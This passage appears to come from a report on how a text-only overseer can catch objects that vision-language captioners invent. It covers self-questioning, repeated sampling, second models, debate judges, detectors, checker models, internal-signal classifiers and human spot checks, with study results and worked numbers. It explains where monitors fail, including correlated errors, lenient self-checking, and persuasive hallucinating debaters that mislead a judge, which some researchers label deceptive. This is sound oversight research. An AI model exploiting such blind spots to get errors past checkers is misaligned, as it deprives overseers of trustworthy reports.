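An overseer who can question the captioner can sometimes get information that the caption doesn't contain. Suppose the caption is again "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", and the overseer asks whether there is a fork. The captioner uses the image again to answer, so its answer may differ between a photograph with a fork and one without, even if it wrote the same caption for both. If it would answer yes in both cases, the answer adds no information.

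### Asking whether the object is there

The simplest follow-up is a yes-or-no question like POPE's, such as "Is there a fork in the image?" In 2023, Li and colleagues compared two models' answers to such questions with their captions. InstructBLIP answered yes for all 664 objects it had mentioned, and MiniGPT-4 did so for 961 of 1,034, or 93%. Li and colleagues took this agreement as a sign that POPE measures what models perceive. For an overseer the agreement is a problem, because the second answer mostly repeats the first. If InstructBLIP's usual CHAIR_i of about 2.5% applied to these captions, about 17 of the 664 objects it confirmed were not in the images.

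Two studies from 2025 are more encouraging. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 denied the presence of about 10% of the objects in its own descriptions. Han, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch*, checked whether such answers are right. They split LLaVA-1.5's descriptions into single claims, turned each into a yes-or-no question for the same model, and compared 100 of its answers with the images.

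| Kind of claim | "No" was right (%) | "Yes" was right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| An object is present | 94 | 97 |
| Objects are in a certain relation | 77 | 74 |
| An object has a certain attribute | 80 | 82 |

These percentages are imprecise because each is based on only about 17 answers on average, but the two studies together still allow a rough estimate. Of every 100 objects LLaVA-1.5 mentions, it would deny about 10, of which 9.4 are invented, and confirm 90, of which 2.7 are invented. Self-questioning would therefore catch about 78% of the invented objects, with less than one false alarm per 100 objects mentioned. The check is much weaker for other claims. When the model confirmed a relation, it was wrong about one time in four.

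The captioners' tendency to answer yes probably explains much of the difference between 2023 and 2025. MiniGPT-4's published POPE scores imply that it answered yes for 27% of absent objects in the random version and 50% in the adversarial one. LLaVA-1.5 answered yes for only about 6% of POPE's absent objects in the experiments by Bendre and colleagues. Sun and colleagues attribute the low rate to its training, which included prompts in a fixed question format. The original LLaVA, which answered yes to nearly everything, would have been useless for checking its own captions.

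Caption length may matter too. InstructBLIP's captions had about eight words and named mostly obvious things, so any object it invented was probably something it had misread and could easily misread again when questioned. In a long description, the language prior causes some of the inventions, and a short question removes the text that led to them. The overseer should therefore ask in a new conversation, because the model may build on a false description that is still in the old one, as models did in MMHalSnowball.

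Developers can also use this kind of disagreement to train a captioner. Han, Hao and colleagues had each model write several descriptions, ranked them by how many of their claims the model later denied, and trained it to prefer the more consistent ones. On the AMBER test, LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate fell from 36.4% to 10.3%. Such training may make questioning the captioner less useful to an overseer, because the captioner is more likely to confirm the hallucinations that remain.

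### Asking for a list instead of a number

An overseer can learn more by asking a captioner a different question than by repeating the same one. In *From Seeing to Reporting*, Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) asked models to list every shape in crowded artificial scenes, with its position, and to state how many there were of each type. For a scene with 173 shapes, GPT-6.1's list matched all of them, but the totals in the same response added up to 188. Over 50 scenes, GPT-6.1 wrote 20 perfect lists, 19 of them with wrong totals. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote 39 perfect lists, all with wrong totals.

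A text-only overseer can find this kind of error by counting the entries in the list. Shi and colleagues' full method is to request the list first, count its entries with a program, and treat "diamond" as another name for a tilted square. This reduced the counting error by 85% for GPT-6.1 and 99% for Sonnet 5.5.

The method helped much less on aerial photographs and document pages, where the two models' lists included only 68% to 88% of the objects. The models' stated totals were close to the number of objects they listed, so comparing the two gave little warning that both were wrong.

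### Asking for ten captions

An overseer can also ask for several captions of the same image and check whether the fork keeps appearing. This works if the captioner chooses its words by sampling and real objects recur more often than invented ones.

The following numbers are illustrative. Take again the 1,000 photographs with the fork caption, 80 of which contain no fork. The overseer gets ten new captions of each photograph and flags the fork if it appears in six or fewer. If a fork appears in each new caption with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance of a flag is

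$$P(\text{flag}) = \sum_{k=0}^{6} \binom{10}{k} q^k (1-q)^{10-k}$$

This is 1.3% for a *q* of 90% and 83% for a *q* of 50%.

| Real forks recur (%) | Invented forks recur (%) | Real forks flagged, of 920 | Invented forks flagged, of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 50 | 12 | 66 |
| 90 | 90 | 12 | 1 |
| 50 | 50 | 762 | 66 |

In the top row, the check works very well. In the middle row, the captioner keeps inventing the fork, and the check finds almost nothing. More captions wouldn't help, because the captioner mentions a fork equally often whether it is real or invented, and more captions would only measure that rate more precisely. The bottom row might apply to a small fork at the edge of the picture, which captioners often leave out. Most of the flags would then be false alarms. The overseer could avoid some of them by counting only captions that contradict the fork, such as one that describes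 someone eating with chopsticks, but such captions are rare.

*Reference-free Hallucination Detection for Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested repeated sampling on real descriptions. LLaVA-1.5-7B described 500 MSCOCO images, and people labelled each sentence as true or hallucinated. The model then wrote ten more descriptions of each image. The most successful check turned each original sentence into multiple-choice questions, answered them from the original and from each new description, and counted the disagreements.

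Li, Geng and colleagues scored each check by the area under its precision-recall curve. This is roughly the share of flagged sentences that are hallucinated, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds for flagging. Repeated sampling scored 54.7%, while flagging at random would score 35.7%. It therefore gave the overseer some information, but far less than in the top row of the table. Checks of this kind also did significantly worse on blurred images.

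Studies of text-only models suggest that sampling misses so many hallucinations because a model can repeat the same error in every answer. In a pilot experiment for *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), a small Llama model answered reading-comprehension questions ten times each. For about 12% of its hallucinations, all ten answers were identical, so comparing them could not have revealed the error. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that such repeated errors stay as frequent or become more frequent as models grow.

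Models may repeat the same errors more often when they reason before answering. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, collected 74,944 answers from the same models with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on. Nobody has shown that captions behave the same way. If they do, a newer captioner that reasons about the image first might invent fewer objects but repeat each invented object more consistently.

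### Asking a different model

Shi and colleagues compared a second opinion from the same model with one from another model. The models had to find the right place to click on a screenshot, such as a menu item the user had described. When a model clicked in the wrong place, the researchers checked whether a second answer landed somewhere else, because that disagreement would alert an overseer.

| Model that made the error | Errors exposed by asking it again (%) | Errors exposed by asking another model (%) |
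|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 17 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 36 | 71 |
| Gemini 3.8 | 27 | 52 |

These models repeated most of their own errors, and taking a vote among three clicks by the same model hardly changed its error rate. Checking against a different model exposed 2 to 3.5 times as many errors but also raised more false alarms. Clicking on a menu item is a different task from describing a photograph, so the exact figures may not apply to captions.

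The limited evidence from descriptions shows no such clear advantage. In another part of their study, Li, Geng and colleagues checked InstructBLIP's sentences against ten descriptions from each of five other models. Their best check scored between 42% and 57%, compared with 29% for chance. LLaVA-1.5-7B beat chance by 15 points when checking InstructBLIP's sentences and by 19 points when checking its own, but the two tests used different descriptions and images, so the results aren't directly comparable. A detector trained on the models' internal activity did better than either, at 61% to 70% on the InstructBLIP sentences, but a text-only overseer can't read that activity.

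### Why different captioners make the same mistake

A second captioner helps most when its errors are independent of the first one's. Suppose both captioners name a fork in a fraction *p* of the photographs without one, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. The chance that the second repeats an invention by the first is then

$$P(\text{second invents it} \mid \text{first invents it}) = p + \rho(1-p)$$

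If *p* is 10% and the errors are independent, the second captioner repeats 8 of the 80 invented forks and exposes the other 72.

In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) measured this correlation for 17 vision-language models from eight families, such as Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL, on questions about images. The correlation averaged 0.67 for two models of the same family and 0.53 for models of different families. With these values in the formula, a second captioner would expose only about 24 of the 80 forks if it came from the same family as the first, and about 34 if it came from another. These figures are only a guide, because Bugaud studied answers rather than captions. Some of the measured correlation may also come from unclear questions or wrong labels, which make many models look wrong at once.

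The 17 models counted as fewer than three independent voters by one statistical measure. On 2.5% of the questions in VQAv2, the largest of the three tests, the majority was wrong although the best single model was generally right. Five of the models belonged to the Qwen2.5-VL family and could outvote better ones. Bugaud therefore had each family agree on one answer before the families voted. This corrected about a quarter of these cases but made the vote slightly worse on some easier questions.

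Models in a family share training data and design. Captioners from different companies may also have learned from the same photographs and captions, in which forks usually accompany plates. They can also share components, since many vision-language models use a ready-made vision encoder, the part that turns an image into numbers, and a ready-made language model.

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) show in *DASH* that different models can share such errors. They searched billions of web images for ones in which a model reports an object that isn't there, using an object detector to confirm its absence. For example, PaliGemma reported a leopard in photographs of beads. The search covered 380 kinds of object and three models, and found about 950,000 such images. The images also caused such errors in seven other models, including Qwen2-VL-72B, then one of the top models with downloadable weights.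 Because the search selected misleading images, ordinary photographs would cause such errors much less often.

Captioners with different encoders can still make the same errors. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) gives examples in which three separately trained models ignored the relevant part of the image and confidently gave the same wrong answer.

An overseer may not know which models are related. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection. More accurate models also tended to agree more when both were wrong. Replacing two captioners with more accurate ones would therefore reduce invented objects, but those that remained might be harder to find by comparing their captions.

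### What to do with a disagreement

If one captioner mentions a fork and another doesn't, the overseer has to decide which caption to trust. A cautious policy would be to delete every object that the second captioner doesn't confirm. Shi and colleagues show that if an invented object and a missing one are equally bad, this policy helps when fewer than half of the unconfirmed objects are real.

The same rule applies to the forks that repeated sampling flags. In the top row of the earlier table, only 12 of the 78 flagged forks are real, so the overseer should delete all 78. In the middle row, 12 of the 13 flagged forks are real, so deleting them would do more harm than good.

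Results for real images also varied. In aerial photographs, only 5% to 22% of the objects that a second report didn't confirm were real, so deleting them helped. In photographs for testing how well models count, the share was 39% to 90%, and deletion made the reports worse in seven of nine comparisons. The overseer can't tell from the text alone whether deletion will help, but the kind of task is a good guide. Shi and colleagues tried keeping every object in the counting photographs, where models tend to miss things, and deleting unconfirmed objects in the other tasks, where models tend to report too many. This rule was right in 85% of trials. It needs no labels for the new images, although Shi and colleagues had used labelled images to learn which tasks belonged in which group. Using five labelled images to predict whether deletion would help was right about as often, in 83% of trials.

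### Letting two captioners argue

A text-only overseer can ask two captioners to defend their answers instead of applying a fixed rule. Adhikari and Lapata tested this in *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) with four vision-language models of about 7 billion parameters: Molmo-O, Molmo-D, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL. The judge was a language model that never received the image. The test used yes-or-no questions from MME and multiple-choice questions from MMMU and MathVista.

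A debate takes place only when two models give different answers to a question:

1. Each model writes a detailed description of the image.
2. The models argue for their own answers over two rounds, with access to the image and to each other's arguments.
3. The judge reads the descriptions and the arguments. It rates each piece of evidence for relevance, acceptability and credibility, and keeps only evidence with top marks for all three.
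4. The judge checks that each model's remaining evidence fits its own description, then chooses an answer. On multiple-choice questions it can reject both.

Adhikari and Lapata also tested consultancy, in which the judge questions one model for two rounds and no opponent replies. The table shows accuracy on the disputed questions only, averaged over each model's opponents and the three tests.

| Model | Alone (%) | After consultancy (%) | After debate (%) |
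|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0 | 59.9 | 60.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2 | 55.3 | 58.6 |
| Molmo-D | 37.7 | 51.7 | 58.7 |
| Molmo-O | 30.7 | 46.5 | 59.3 |

Choosing one of the two answers at random would have been right about 42% of the time, so the judge learned something from the debates. The benefit was much smaller for an overseer who already knew which model was best. Debate improved on Qwen2.5-VL's own answers by 5.5 points, and consultancy with Qwen2.5-VL achieved nearly all of that gain without an opponent. Both methods did worse when one model was much more accurate than the other.

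Some of the gain may have come from the judge's own reasoning. The judge had 32 billion parameters and had learned from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, although Adhikari and Lapata present debate as a way for weak models to supervise stronger ones. Its only disadvantage relative to the debaters was that it couldn't see the image. MMMU and MathVista require a lot of reasoning, and systems such as RAPID also improved on such problems by passing a vision model's text to a better reasoner. The results don't show how well the judge would settle a simple dispute about whether an image contains a fork.

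The judge is instructed to treat detailed evidence as more credible, which could favour a captioner that invented a fork, since "a fork to the left of the plate" is more detailed than "no fork". Checking the claim against that captioner's own description wouldn't help if the description also mentions the fork. Adhikari and Lapata acknowledge that an eloquent model with hallucinated descriptions can mislead the judge, and suggest giving the judge partial access to the image.

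Adhikari and Lapata also compared how often each model convinced the judge with how often it was right. In debates the two rates were close, and more accurate models generally won more often, although LLaVA-OneVision won less often on the tests where it was more accurate. In consultancy, every model except Qwen2.5-VL convinced the judge much more often than it was right. They call such models "deceptive", but honest mistakes would produce the same result. A close match between the two rates also doesn't guarantee that the judge chose correctly. A model that is right half the time and wins half its debates could be winning the ones where it is wrong, so the judge's accuracy is the better measure.

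Training on the judge's explanations from debates raised the average score of LLaVA-1.5, which took no part in the debates, from 45.3% to 52.1% over the three tests. Training on explanations from consultancy lowered it to 43.4%. A later system, *WISE*, combines models that solve problems from images, models that criticise and weight the solutions, some of them possibly without the image, and a text-only coordinator. It improved results on mathematical problems, but how well such a system handles invented objects again remains open.

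Debate can't correct an error that both models make, because they have nothing to dispute. Judging by the number of debates that Adhikari and Lapata report, two models disagreed on about 28% of MME's questions on average. The questions are yes-or-no, so when two models disagree, one must be right. Because the models' average accuracy was 75%, both must have been wrong on roughly 11% of all the questions, compared with about 6% if their errors had been independent. An average model therefore shared more than two fifths of its errors with its opponent, and these never reached the judge.

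## Which checks need something that looks at the image?

If two captioners both mention a fork that isn't in a photo of a plate of broccoli, comparing their captions won't expose the error. A text-only overseer can use a check that examines the image and reports the result in text. The check can be an object detector, a second vision-language model, a program that reads the captioner's internal signals, or a person who looks at a sample of the photographs. Any of these can miss an invented object or reject a true statement.

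### An object detector for each noun

Ge, Zeng and colleagues, in *Visual Fact Checker*, describe a system from the chip company NVIDIA that corrects captions in five steps:

1. Two vision-language models, LLaVA and Kosmos-2, each describe the image.
2. A language model merges the two descriptions into one.
3. The language model lists the objects in the merged description that a detector could look for.
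4. An object detector that accepts any noun as a search term looks for each of them in the image.
5. The language model deletes the objects that the detector didn't find and keeps the rest.

For the broccoli photograph, the detector would search for a fork, and if it found none, the language model would delete "and a fork". The method assumes that a detector is more reliable than a captioner. When the detector misses a real fork, the language model deletes a true statement.

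Suppose again that a captioner writes the fork caption for 1,000 photographs, 80 of which contain no fork, and that the detector finds 90% of real forks but wrongly reports a fork in 20% of the photographs without one. The system would delete 64 of the 80 invented forks and 92 of the 920 real ones. Only 2% of the remaining forks would be invented, down from 8%, but most of the deletions would be mistakes. These error rates are illustrative. Ge and colleagues evaluated whole captions, using two automatic similarity scores, human ratings and GPT-4V's judgement, so we can't tell from their results how often the detector misses real objects or reports absent ones.

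For photographs, the detector checks only whether objects exist, not whether the caption describes them correctly. The system also describes 3D models, for which shape and colour matter more. For these, the language model writes up to five questions about the description, and LLaVA-1.5 answers them from the image. But LLaVA-1.5 is also one of the two models that wrote the descriptions, so it is partly checking its own output.

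### A second model for each sentence

A vision-language model can check a whole sentence, including colours, numbers and relations. *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such models do this. People labelled about 104,000 sentences, most of them from ten captioners, as correct or incorrect. Each checker received an image and one sentence, and scored how well they matched from 0 to 100.

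The table shows the AUROC, which is the chance that a checker gives a random correct sentence a higher score than a random incorrect one. Guessing would give 50%. The columns show whose captions the checker checked.

| Checker | ShareGPT4V (%) | Llama 4 (%) | GPT-4o (%) | GPT-5 (%) | Gemini 3 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.2 | 83.0 | 80.7 | 75.8 | 54.2 |
| GPT-5 | 85.4 | 78.4 | 72.3 | 69.8 | 60.4 |
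| GPT-5-mini | 81.5 | 73.0 | 69.7 | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| Llama 4 | 80.8 | 59.9 | 67.8 | 65.8 | 56.2 |
| GPT-4o | 75.8 | 63.9 | 58.2 | 55.9 | 58.9 |

Better captioners made fewer errors, but those errors were harder to find. ShareGPT4V, from 2023, made a mistake in 26.6% of its sentences and GPT-5 in 6.5%. None of the 21 checkers scored above 62.2% on Gemini 3 Pro's captions. Newer models may be better checkers, but newer captioners may also make subtler mistakes.

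Some models are more lenient when checking their own captions. A model's low score on its own captions doesn't prove this, since those captions may be hard for any model to check, so it's better to compare two checkers on the same captions. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than GPT-5 on captions by GPT-4o and GPT-5, but 6 points lower on its own captions. The results on Gemini 3 Pro's captions are less precise because those captions contain only about 190 incorrect sentences. Llama 4 was 2 points behind GPT-5-mini on GPT-4o's captions and 13 points behind on its own. GPT-5 showed no clear drop on its own captions. An overseer should therefore avoid using the same model to write and check captions unless someone has measured how well it detects its own errors.

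The overseer has to choose a cutoff score for keeping sentences. Saito and colleagues kept only the 20% of sentences that Llama 4 scored highest. Among GPT-4o's sentences, this lowered the share of incorrect ones from 8.2% to 5.0%. Out of 1,000 sentences, the overseer would keep 200, including 10 incorrect ones, and discard about 728 correct ones. That may be acceptable for choosing training data, which was the purpose here, but a reasoner would lose most of the description.

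*ZINA* (Wada, Matsuda and colleagues, 2025) gives both error rates directly for MHaluBench, a test in which people labelled segments of captions and of answers about images. The Gemini checkers without tools reasoned about the image step by step. UniHD also uses tools such as an object detector and a program that reads text in images.

| Checker | False segments missed (%) | True segments flagged (%) |
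|---|---|---|
| Gemini, no examples in the prompt | 52.3 | 12.3 |
| Gemini, two examples in the prompt | 28.9 | 16.2 |
| UniHD with Gemini | 21.2 | 21.5 |
| UniHD with GPT | 9.0 | 29.2 |
| ZINA | 6.5 | 23.7 |

False alarms would matter more with a good captioner than they did in this test, where about two thirds of the segments were false. If ZINA had the same error rates on 1,000 sentences by GPT-5, of which 65 were wrong, it would flag 61 of the wrong ones and 221 correct ones, so only about one flag in five would be right.

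### Marking the false words

An overseer would learn more from a checker that identified the false word. ZINA does this, and also gives a correction and one of six error types: objects, attributes, numbers, text in the image, relations, and names of people or places. One vision-language model lists the suspicious words and their error types, and an ordinary program tags them in the caption. A second model examines each tagged word in context and keeps or replaces it. Because the program copies the rest of the caption, the models can't accidentally change it.

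Wada and colleagues tested ZINA on 400 descriptions in which people had marked the false words. ZINA reached an F1 of 45.2%, and GPT-4o reached 29.4%. The measure is strict because both the word and the type of error have to match. They note that ZINA often misses hallucinations.

Even these results may overstate how well the models would do in a caption pipeline. Besides the image, they received a long, accurate description written by a person, which an overseer wouldn't normally have. GPT-4o still scored 27.0% without the image, so it could do much of the task by comparing the two texts. The image mattered more when GPT-4o followed ZINA's two-stage procedure, raising its score from 21.9% to 31.8%, according to the supplement to *ZINA*.

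Saito and colleagues found the same task difficult without a reference description. When they told models that a sentence contained an error and asked which words were wrong, the best model had an average precision of only 24.2%. An overseer should therefore treat a marked word as a hint about where to look, and not assume that the rest of the sentence is true.

### Errors that evaluators overlook

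Developers also use vision-language models to grade other models' answers. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into good answers about images and checked whether the grade changed. For example, they changed strawberries into raspberries, or gave a pedestrian a red shopping bag that wasn't in the picture. People reviewed all the edits and set aside 473 that they judged harmless, such as paraphrases, leaving 1,253 answers with real errors.

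The table shows how often each model failed to change its grade after a real error and how often it changed its grade after a harmless edit. The models gave either one overall grade or separate grades for criteria such as trustworthiness and visual grounding.

| Evaluator | Real errors missed, one grade (%) | Harmless edits that changed the grade (%) | Real errors missed, separate grades (%) | Harmless edits that changed a grade (%) |
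|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.3 | 56.6 | 27.8 | 64.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.1 | 52.2 | 28.2 | 71.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.6 | 56.9 | 24.6 | 73.7 |
| Qwen3.5 | 40.6 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 57.5 |

Separate grades caught more errors, but they also changed more often after harmless edits, probably in part because several grades have more chances to change than one. With separate grades, GPT-5.4's grades changed after 71.8% of real errors and 71.6% of harmless edits, so a change was almost no evidence of an error. These figures don't include the size of the changes, and real errors may have lowered the grades more than harmless edits did.

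The models did better when they compared the original answer with the faulty one. Using separate criteria, they failed to prefer the original in only 11.6% to 15.7% of cases. But they also preferred the original to a harmlessly edited version about 78% to 88% of the time, so some of this success may have little to do with the image. An overseer with only one caption has no correct version to compare it with.

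Written explanations are slightly more informative than grades. Khan and colleagues found that the evaluator sometimes mentioned an error in its explanation without lowering the grade, so an overseer should read both.

Tests with inserted errors may also make checkers look better than they are. In HalDec-Bench, GPT-5-mini scored 69.7% on GPT-4o's natural errors, but 94.6% on FOIL, an older test in which a program inserted the errors. Khan and colleagues tried to make their errors subtle, which should reduce this problem.

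### Reading the captioner's own signals

The captioner's internal activity contains information that is missing from its text. In *MetaToken*, Fieback, Spiegelberg and Gottschalk (2024) trained a small classifier on this information. For each object in a description, the classifier estimates the chance that the object is not in the image. Its inputs are the probability of the object word, the word's position, several measures of the captioner's uncertainty, the number of times the description mentions the object, and the average attention to the image from each of the captioner's 32 attention heads.

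The classifier learned from descriptions that CHAIR had labelled. Once trained, it needs no human annotations, and computing its inputs takes less than a tenth of a second per image. Its AUROC was between 87% and 92% across four captioners and two sets of images, compared with 61% to 73% for the word's probability alone.

The overseer can catch more invented objects by accepting more false alarms. The table shows this trade-off for two captioners on MSCOCO images.

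| Invented objects found (%) | Real objects flagged, InstructBLIP (%) | Flags that were right, InstructBLIP (%) | Real objects flagged, mPLUG-Owl (%) | Flags that were right, mPLUG-Owl (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 9.4 | 46.5 | 11.9 | 71.9 |
| 80 | 15.9 | 37.0 | 18.8 | 64.8 |
| 90 | 29.5 | 26.3 | 31.6 | 55.1 |

The false alarm rates are similar, but a flag is more likely to be correct for mPLUG-Owl because about 30% of the objects that model mentioned were hallucinated, compared with 10% for InstructBLIP.

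The most informative inputs were the number of mentions and the attention to the image. Position added little, although Chen and colleagues had found that position alone was nearly as good as the best method they tested. It may have added little because another high-ranking input, the combined probability of all the words so far, also depends on how much text came before.

MetaToken gets all its information about the image from the captioner. If the captioner mistakes a serving tool for a fork with high confidence, the signals MetaToken uses may look the same as for a real fork. The method also requires access to the captioner's internals, which users of commercial models usually lack. It checks only objects and learns any mistakes in the CHAIR labels used to train it. Fieback and colleagues trained and tested it on the same kinds of images, so a new captioner or a new kind of image would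 probably require new labelled examples.

### What a message could carry besides prose

The captioner or a checker could send evidence along with the caption. The reports in Hossain and colleagues' pipeline already contain such evidence. For each object, a report can include a label, the coordinates of a box around it, a confidence value, its main colours and its position relative to other objects. The report also includes an estimate of how near or far things are.

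| Evidence | What a text-only overseer can check | What remains an assertion |
|---|---|---|
| A box around each object | Whether the number of boxes matches the number in the caption, and whether their coordinates fit words such as "left of" | That the box contains a fork |
| A confidence value | Whether similar values were accurate in the past, if someone has compared them with images | That the value is equally reliable for this image |
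| A separate detector's list | Whether the caption names something the detector didn't find | That the detector found and named everything correctly |
| A marked word with a correction | Whether the correction contradicts the rest of the caption | That the original word was false |

A box mainly helps the next checker that has the image, because a person can look at one small region instead of the whole photograph. For the text-only overseer, adding coordinates to "a fork" only makes the same claim more precise, which may make an invented fork more convincing.

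Confidence values help an overseer decide which captions to send to someone who can look at the image. They have to be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the claims marked 80% are true. MetaToken's estimates were off by only about 1 to 2 percentage points on average, but it was tested on images like those it had learned from. The confidence figures in MacLeod and colleagues' study didn't even reliably separate true captions from false ones. Leaving the values out can also mislead, because a bare list of objects could contain many weak guesses. Hossain and colleagues, for example, kept every detection with a confidence of at least 10%.

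The usefulness of structured evidence also depends on the language model that interprets it. The same pipeline was 87.5% accurate on POPE's random version with a 7-billion-parameter language model, but only 55.9% accurate with a 1-billion-parameter one. On a separate test of spatial relations, the pipeline was only 55.2% accurate, even though its reports included coordinates. Its published precision and recall imply that it accepted about 81% of the false relations.

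### Spot checks by people

Someone who can see the photographs can check a random sample of captions and report the result to the overseer. Suppose a fraction *p* of all captions contain an invented object. The chance of finding none in *n* random captions is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If *n* is 300 and *p* is 1%, this chance is 4.9%. An inspector who finds 300 clean captions in a sample of 300 can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1%. For a clean sample, the limit is approximately 3/*n*, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean captions. If the inspector finds three inventions among 300 captions, the limit rises to about 2.6%.

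The calculation assumes that the inspector notices every invention. If the inspector notices only 80% of them, the limit after a clean sample of 300 is about 1.25%. Subtle errors are easy to overlook, so Saito and colleagues had reviewers check the first annotators' work. When they rechecked 539 finished labels, 97% were correct.

A low overall rate can also hide failures on rare images. Suppose one photograph in 1,000 shows a medicine label and the captioner misreads every one. A random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing no medicine labels. The overall rate can be below 1% even though the captioner fails everyone who needs it to read a dose. Sampling each important kind of image separately solves this, but the overseer needs 300 medicine labels to get the same assurance about them.

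A clean sample is also weak evidence about images from a different source. In tests by Fieback and colleagues, InstructBLIP invented 10.4% of the objects it mentioned for MSCOCO photographs and 22.1% for street scenes. MiniGPT-4's rate rose from 13.6% to 29.1%. Differences between the two sets of annotations may explain part of these increases. In HalDec-Bench, captioners made more errors on illustrations and images of text than on buildings and scenery. The overseer needs a new sample if an app's users start photographing documents instead of rooms, or if the captioner changes.

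### When the checker shares the captioner's errors

Automatic checkers also make mistakes about what an image shows, so the overseer needs some reason to trust them. If another model checks the checker, the overseer needs a reason to trust that model too. A checker, like a second captioner, helps most when its errors are independent of the original captioner's.

Suppose the captioner invents a fork in 8% of its captions, and the checker wrongly confirms 20% of absent forks overall. If their errors are independent, an invented fork remains in 1.6% of captions after checking. If the same photographs tend to mislead both, the checker might confirm 60% of the captioner's invented forks, leaving them in 4.8% of captions. The checker's overall accuracy could be the same in both cases.

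Saito and colleagues found one way captioners and checkers can share errors. They measured the probability Llama 4 assigned to each sentence when it was paired with a random image, which mostly reflects the model's language prior. Incorrect sentences tended to get higher probabilities than correct ones. A captioner may therefore write a false sentence because it sounds natural, and a checker with a similar language prior may accept it for the same reason. Llama 4 still detected many errors, so the language prior doesn't fully determine its verdicts. Checkers also gave higher scores to sentences from the beginning of a caption, whether or not they were true, even though the checkers' input didn't indicate where each sentence appeared.

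An object detector should be less affected by this problem, because it doesn't choose objects to fit a sentence about a plate of broccoli. It is probably most useful for catching objects that come from the captioner's language prior. It may be less useful when the captioner has misread a shape, since a serving tool that looks like a fork could mislead both.

Combining checkers helps if their errors differ. Averaging the scores of Llama 4 and GPT-5-mini gave an AUROC 2.7 to 4.5 points higher than the better of the two for six of eight captioners. The gain was only 1.7 points on Gemini 3 Pro's captions, which were hard for both checkers. On Llama 4's own captions, the average was 0.7 points worse than GPT-5-mini alone.

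A poor checker can make captions worse if it also rewrites them. Fieback and colleagues tested LURE, which uses a model built on MiniGPT-4 to replace suspicious objects. LURE lowered mPLUG-Owl's share of invented objects from 30.2% to 14.2%, but raised InstructBLIP's from 10.4% to 10.9%. MiniGPT-4 invents more objects than InstructBLIP, and LURE flagged 42% of InstructBLIP's real objects, so LURE probably replaced some real objects with invented ones. When MetaToken selected the objects to replace, it flagged only 9.4% of the real ones, and InstructBLIP's share of invented objects fell to 9.8%.

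People can measure the combined error rate, without knowing whether the two models' errors are independent, by comparing a random sample of approved captions with the photographs. If they find no inventions in 300 captions, fewer than about 1% of approved captions for images of the same kind contain one. They can also sample the rejected captions to estimate how many true statements the checker is throwing away.
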